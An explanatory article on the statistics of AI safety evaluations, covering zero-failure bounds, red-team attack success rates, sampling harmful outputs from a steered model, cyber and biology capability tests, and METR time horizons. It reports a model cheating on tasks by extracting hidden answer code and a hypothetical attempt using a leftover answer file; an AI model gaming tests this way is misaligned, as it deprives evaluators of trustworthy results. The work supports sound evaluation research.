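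Twenty clean trials give an upper bound of 14% on the harm rate, and 100 give 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research group, applies the bound to existing test sets. No harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, would give a bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A clean result on the largest of the eight sets reviewed, which has 2,100 items, would give 0.14%. These bounds are one-sided. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so its limit for 520 clean trials is higher, at 0.71%.

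After one failure, the bound is the rate at which a test would have at most one failure 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05.$$

After one failure in $n$ trials, the upper bound is about $4.7/n$, and after two it is about $6.3/n$. One failure in 520 trials gives an observed rate of 0.19% and an upper bound of 0.91%. To bring the bound back to 0.57%, the evaluator would need about 825 trials in total with no further failures.

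### What a bound still permits

Multiplying a bound by the expected number of requests gives an upper limit on the number of harmful outputs. If a service receives a million requests a day that resemble the test prompts, a bound of 0.57% means up to 5,700 harmful outputs a day, and a bound of 0.14% means up to 1,400. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about 3 million trials with no harmful outputs. The true number could still be zero in each case. The calculation covers only requests like those in the test, which may be a small share of all traffic.

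Averaging the bounds for separate categories gives too high a bound on the average harm rate. If a test covers ten kinds of harm with 52 clean trials each, every category has a bound of 5.6%, and so does their average. But the 520 trials together limit the average harm rate to 0.57%. The averaged bound ignores how unlikely it is that all ten categories had clean results by luck. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

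### How the prior changes the answer

With a uniform prior, $n$ trials without a failure give a Beta$(1,\,n+1)$ posterior for the harm rate. The rate then has a 95% probability of being below about $3/(n+1)$, almost the same as the rule of three's bound of $3/n$. Other priors can give very different results, because there are no observed failures to outweigh the prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The table shows the posterior under three priors.

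| Prior | Average risk after the data | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Informed, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.022% | 0.11% |

Winkler and colleagues prefer an informed prior because the other two treat a risk above 50% as just as likely as one below it. They based theirs on the judgements that the new agent's expected risk equals the old agent's and that there is a 95% chance the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these mild-sounding judgements puts half its probability on risks below about one in 700 million, which explains much of the low bound. An evaluator who takes a prior from an earlier model should therefore check what else that prior implies and also report the bound under a uniform prior.

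An upper bound can also mislead when it is used in another calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate, 1 in 14,000. Similarly, an evaluator who uses an upper bound as a judge's false-positive rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula will subtract too many false alarms and underestimate the harm rate.

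### The evidence in a clean test

StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, has 313 items. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of that size will find no harm 73% of the time, because $0.999^{313}=0.73$. Kaur calculates that this probability is 59% for a test with 520 items and 12% for one with 2,100. Reducing it below 5% takes 2,995 items.

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two possible harm rates, a higher one $p_u$ and a lower one $p_s$. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate:

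$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 provides no evidence for either rate. With 520 clean trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$, the test needs approximately

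$$n=\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

clean trials. The table gives Kaur's figures for separating a harm rate from one half as large.

| Higher harm rate | Clean trials for a ratio of 0.1 | For a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01% is easier than distinguishing it from one of 0.05%. After about 2,560 trials with no failures, the likelihood of the 0.1% rate is one-tenth that of the 0.01% rate. Detecting a difference between two models is harder than drawing a conclusion about one. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a two-sided test with 80% power needs about 4,670 prompts for each model.

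A single failure in $n$ trials has a likelihood ratio of

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The next table compares the two results for 520 trials, again with the lower rate set to half the higher one.

| Higher harm rate | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

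According to Kaur, a clean test and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates being compared is 0.13%. Below 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, the clean test is stronger, and the failure still favours the higher rate. Above 0.27%, the clean test remains stronger, but both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more failures. Kaur's example of a clean test carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one failure uses a harm rate of 1%, which is in this last range.

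One failure is therefore modest evidence about how often harm occurs. A likelihood ratio of 1.54 raises a probability from 50% to 61%. The failure is much stronger evidence that the model can produce the harmful output, provided that others can reproduce it and the scoring is right.

The formulas in Kaur's preprint are elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check. They use assumed harm rates, so the results describe what a test of a given size could establish rather than how safe current models are.

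### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 groups of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. If each group's harm rate is drawn separately from a beta distribution, the upper bound after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to 0.82%. The rule of three would give 1.1% with the effective sample size of 274. Kaur recommends modelling the groups directly, because the effective sample size comes from a variance formula that only roughly indicates the probability of seeing no failures.

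The unit of analysis also has to match the claim. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for that share is 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five bad responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%, and the published count does not narrow that range.

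If the evaluator draws prompts at random and runs each one once, the bound applies to the average harm rate, even if the rate varies between prompts. That average can change after the test when the developer updates the model or users learn which prompts produce harmful outputs.

Running each prompt once also gives little information about individual prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any special attack. They first took one *greedy* response to each request, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 responses per request.

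| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column includes any false alarms from the AI judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge made fewer of these errors, at least on that model's responses. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change a request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

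### Failures found by searching

Red teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, often adapt each prompt to the model's previous answers. A harmful output found this way proves that the failure is possible, but not how common it is, because they selected the prompt for producing it. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts and finds one that always produces a harmful output. Neither that prompt's 100% success rate nor its 0.01% share of the search is the share of users who would write it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimised searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Searches can also miss common failures if they try the wrong kinds of prompts.

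Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful campaign depends on how often such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. For example, if those chances were 90% and 10%, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable would be $0.1/0.9=0.11$. If they were 90% and 85%, the ratio would be 0.67, which is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate the chance of success against an unsafe model by running the same kind of campaign on a model known to be unsafe.

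Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. They accept that red teaming can prove that failures exist, but show that published success rates often measure different things. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a competing attack, GCG, on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation made 392 attempts at each request and used a scoring model to pick the best, while GCG produced a single output. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

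The average rate of harmful outputs can stay flat while pass@k, the chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts, rises. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 samples per request and setting, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

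They also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeated sampling. Sampling 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests at a high temperature gave a success rate of 83% on another Llama 2 model. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap isn't reliable, but a new attack should at least beat repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering it would count as a successful attack without breaking any reasonable policy.

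### Stopping at a convenient moment

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. To claim a harm rate below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each of these tests on its own would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time. But an evaluator who starts with 299 trials and extends the test to the next size whenever there are too many failures has a 10.7% chance of wrongly making the claim by trial 773.

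Stopping at the first failure can bias the estimated failure rate upward. If an evaluator tests until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of trials, the reported rate averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%.

*Sequential methods* allow repeated looks at the data. The simplest is to plan the looks in advance and divide the 5% error among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, the first would require 437 clean trials instead of 299.

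Another method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. To separate harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator starts the ratio at 1, multiplies it by $0.99/0.995$ after each clean trial and doubles it after each failure. The test stops when the ratio reaches 20, which favours the higher rate, or 1/20, which favours the lower. With no failures, the ratio reaches 1/20 after 595 trials, and each failure adds about 140 trials. Five failures in the first 98 trials would bring the ratio to 20. If either rate is the true one, the chance of ever reaching the wrong limit is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results.

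A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every trial, with a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator can stop at any time, but the intervals are wider as a result. After 520 trials with no harm, a basic version that gives every possible harm rate equal weight has an upper bound of 1.8%, compared with 0.57% for a test of fixed size.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

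A test with no observed failures doesn't distinguish a prompt that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing harm from one that has a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues use this difference to forecast failures in larger deployments. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a specified behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values.

Their method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that at high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ is close to a straight line:

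$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. In a hypothetical example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has 1.7%.

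Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than repeated sampling. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

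In a smaller experiment that instead sampled full responses and checked them for a key ingredient, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This experiment included only substances for which none of an initial hundred prompts had an elicitation probability above 50%.

These forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt. The fitted line also depends on only ten prompts. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasts from a thousand prompts to billions of requests remain unverified.

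### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare probability by making the event common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They sample $k$ responses $x_i$ from this unsafe version and estimate the original model's harm probability as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

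where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the response under the original and the unsafe model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model responds harmfully a quarter of the time, and its harmful responses have an average weight $p/q$ of 0.0004. Among 500 samples, about 125 are harmful, and the estimate is $125\times0.0004/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would find no harmful ones 95% of the time.

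Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time, so they are a weak check on the rarest cases.

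The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe model can produce every response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models or by switching back to the original partway through a response. But some responses may still be too rare to appear in the sample. If half of the original model's harmful responses are of a kind that the unsafe model produces once in 100,000 samples, 500 samples will usually miss them and the estimate will be about half the true value. Occasional very large estimates offset this, but only across many runs. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations.

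Researchers can search for rare inputs in a similar way. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random text would make a tiny language model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's activations. Both were better than ordinary sampling, which almost always gives zero. Wu and Hilton expect importance sampling to fail when the search finds no input that triggers the behaviour. The experiments also covered only single tokens in models of up to four layers, which are very different from harmful behaviour in a commercial system.

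### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met the same problem in safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing and the analyst has no prior knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

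$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is thus a 50% chance of another 1,000. The program would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion. A strong prior shortens the test, but only because the analyst already assumes most of the conclusion. In one of their examples, an analyst who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with a 1,000-hour test must already believe, before testing, that the median is about a million.

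Repairing faults brings diminishing returns because frequent faults tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. A less than fourfold improvement therefore took almost twelve times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean runs are only partial evidence about the repaired program. The same applies to a language model retrained after a failed test.

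Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, an analyst with a uniform prior should give the next one an 11/12 probability of success. Comparing independently written versions of a program can reveal errors, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining such evidence supports a stronger claim, though in their view still far short of $10^{-9}$.

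In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they rejected the common reading that this argument had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the larger doubt was whether the test equipment and the rule for recognising failures were reliable. For language models, that rule is often an AI judge. If the judge detects 80% of harmful outputs, $n$ unflagged trials support a bound of $3.75/n$ on the rate of harmful outputs, instead of $3/n$. If it never recognises one kind of harm, no number of unflagged trials can limit how often that harm occurs.

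## Dangerous-capability tests with a handful of trials

Developers and government institutes test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These *dangerous-capability tests* measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed, rather than how often it causes harm. One attempt can use a hundred million tokens or eight weeks of a volunteer's time, so important conclusions often rest on about ten attempts.

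### Three attacks in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the same model saved later. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

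Three completions show that the first checkpoint could carry out this attack, but its success rate is much less certain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. Even at 11% per attempt, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 69% of the time, so the uncertainty may not change what a defender should do.

The ten attempts per checkpoint give only weak evidence that the newer one is better. Its interval is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. *Fisher's exact test* gives a p-value of 0.37, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the nine completions were distributed at random among the 20 attempts. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the test would be significant only 12% of the time, and a reliable comparison would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint. With independent uniform priors, the same data give a 90% probability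 that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate.

Other evidence makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger.

All ten attempts in each set were on the same network, The Last Ones, so the intervals describe success on that network, not on company networks in general. AISI has a sample of only two networks for the broader claim. Neither had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more tokens to improve the results. AISI also did not conclude from the first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower that the model was unable to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in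 the ordinary office part of the network.

### No significant difference in a wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, is a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

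Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A one-sided Fisher's test for a benefit from language models gave $p=0.759$.

An interval for the difference is more informative. The Wilson intervals for the two groups are 2.0% to 12.6% and 2.8% to 14.5%. A standard method, due to Robert Newcombe, combines the distances between each rate and its limits. In percentage points, the limits for the difference are

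$$-1.4-\sqrt{3.2^2+7.9^2}=-9.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad-1.4+\sqrt{7.4^2+3.7^2}=6.9.$$

An increase of 6.9 points would take the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. The trial is therefore compatible with language models either doubling the completion rate or lowering it. The risk ratio, one group's rate divided by the other's, is 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which supports the same conclusion.

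The trial could have detected only a very large effect. With five completions in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the rate, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given 90% power, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculate that, at the internet group's observed completion rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

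To show that uplift is absent, researchers have to decide in advance how much uplift would matter, then show that the upper limit of the confidence interval is below that threshold. If the threshold is 5 percentage points and the true completion rate is 6% in both groups, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps. These results are reasons to suspect a modest benefit, but they come from a post-hoc analysis and apply only to language models from mid-2025.

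One secondary result, on the cell-growing task, depended on how dropouts were counted. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures unless they had succeeded, which gave success rates of 69% and 55% ($p=0.059$). Among regular attenders only, the rates were 80% and 62% ($p=0.025$). The main analysis is safer because language models may have influenced who kept attending.

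### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
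2. The model attempts each task several times, six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length $t$:
$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}.$$
Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.
4. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. METR refits the curve each time and takes the middle 95% of the horizons.

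For example, a hypothetical model with $h=12$ hours and $\beta=0.6$ passes 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none was longer than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) review of its modelling assumptions. The upper limit of 55 hours therefore comes from extending the curve beyond the longest task in the suite. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

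Adding longer tasks helps more than repeating the existing ones. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. High reliability requires many more tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is consistent with the rule of three.

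The bootstrap interval reflects the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts, but not the choice of analysis. The table, based on figures from METR's review, shows how some alternative analyses change the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours, with great uncertainty |
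| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |

In the last row, a better record oddly lowers the model's horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve decline more slowly, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks, so removing those failures shortens the horizon.

Other adjustments raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's score.

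The figures above for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 come from METR's older task suite. METR has since revised its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### One model, three time horizons

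The scoring rule can matter more than the sampling error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
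| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. The bootstrap resamples attempts that METR has already scored, so it cannot reflect doubt about the scores. Leaving out the cheating attempts does not solve this, because several of the most informative long tasks would then have no data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

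Each rule also has a different estimand. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as intended. This may understate its capability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. METR's standard rule is therefore not the cautious one for claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the attempt.

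METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did not establish it.

### Deciding at a threshold

A safety policy may require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. A developer who claims that a model is below or above that level should show that the whole confidence interval, not just the point estimate, is on the claimed side.

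In a study of research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a policy set its threshold at a doubling, the estimate alone would suggest that Anthropic had not reached it, but the interval extends above 2, so it might have. METR's range for the true figure was wider, from 1.3 to 3, because the estimate also depends on how well the benchmarks represent progress.

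People also have to interpret the policy. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

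How much certainty to demand depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let $C$ be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and $L$ the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent that loss, they are worth applying when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If omitting needed safeguards is nine times as bad as applying unneeded ones, safeguards are worth applying when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. In a hypothetical example, a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate exceeds 10%, and it fails all ten of its attempts. With a uniform prior, the probability that it is dangerous is still $0.9^{11}=31\%$, so the safeguards are worth applying. It would take 21 failures in a row to bring that probability below 10%.

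Evaluators should specify before the first attempt which results would change the decision. For example, they might plan 30 attempts and treat the capability as below the threshold only if every attempt fails. The 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 9.5% in that case. A single success would raise it to 14.9%, and the safeguards would apply. Without such a rule, a developer who sees one success can call it a fluke, or keep testing until the average looks better.

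### Would this rule flag every model?

A critic can object that upper bounds from tiny tests would flag nearly every model. Ten attempts without a success have an upper bound of 26%, so with a threshold of 10%, even a model with no ability would need safeguards. Larger tests also produce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 26% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, which would be enough to flag it. Unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks, and people may stop taking warnings seriously if every model triggers one.

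The objection is correct about ten-attempt tests, but it is a reason to improve the tests. If no result could clear a model, the test cannot support a claim that the capability is absent. A rule based on point estimates or significance tests would hide this problem and reward developers for running fewer attempts, since a small test rarely detects a capability. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer who believes a model is harmless has a reason to collect more data.

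A high upper bound can also lead to further testing before it leads to restrictions. Results from intermediate steps can help narrow the range. If a model never gets past step 5 of a 32-step attack, its chance of finishing is probably far below 26%, although the binomial formula doesn't use that information. Results from easier tasks or similar models can help too, as in METR's judgement about Sol. The evaluator then has to explain how much of the conclusion depends on this outside evidence.

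These replies are stronger for automated tests, where running 30 attempts instead of ten may be practical, than for laboratory trials, which may never have 350 people per group. If a trial is smaller than that, a developer may reasonably decide based on all the evidence, but should not say the trial ruled out the capability.

### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 32 different simulated networks. The test and its results are invented.

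| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can take over fewer than 10% of undefended networks of this kind, with 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Unit of analysis | One network, attempted once |
| Counts | 32 attempts started, 30 scored, no successes |
| Scoring rule | Full control of the network is a success; using an answer file left in the test environment is a failure (one attempt did this) |
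| Exclusions | Two networks crashed before the model's first action |
| Interval | One-sided 95% upper bound of 9.5% |
| Decision rule, fixed in advance | Apply safeguards unless the upper bound is below 10% |
| Other treatments | Upper bound of 14.9% if the answer-file attempt counts as a success, or 18.4% if only the two excluded attempts do |

The result meets the decision rule, but changing the score of one attempt would reverse the decision. A headline of "0% success" would hide this. The evaluator can resolve the uncertainty by removing the answer file, repairing the two crashed networks and rerunning those three attempts, under a procedure written into the plan beforehand. If all three fail, the result is no successes on 32 networks, with an upper bound of 8.9% and no disputed attempts.
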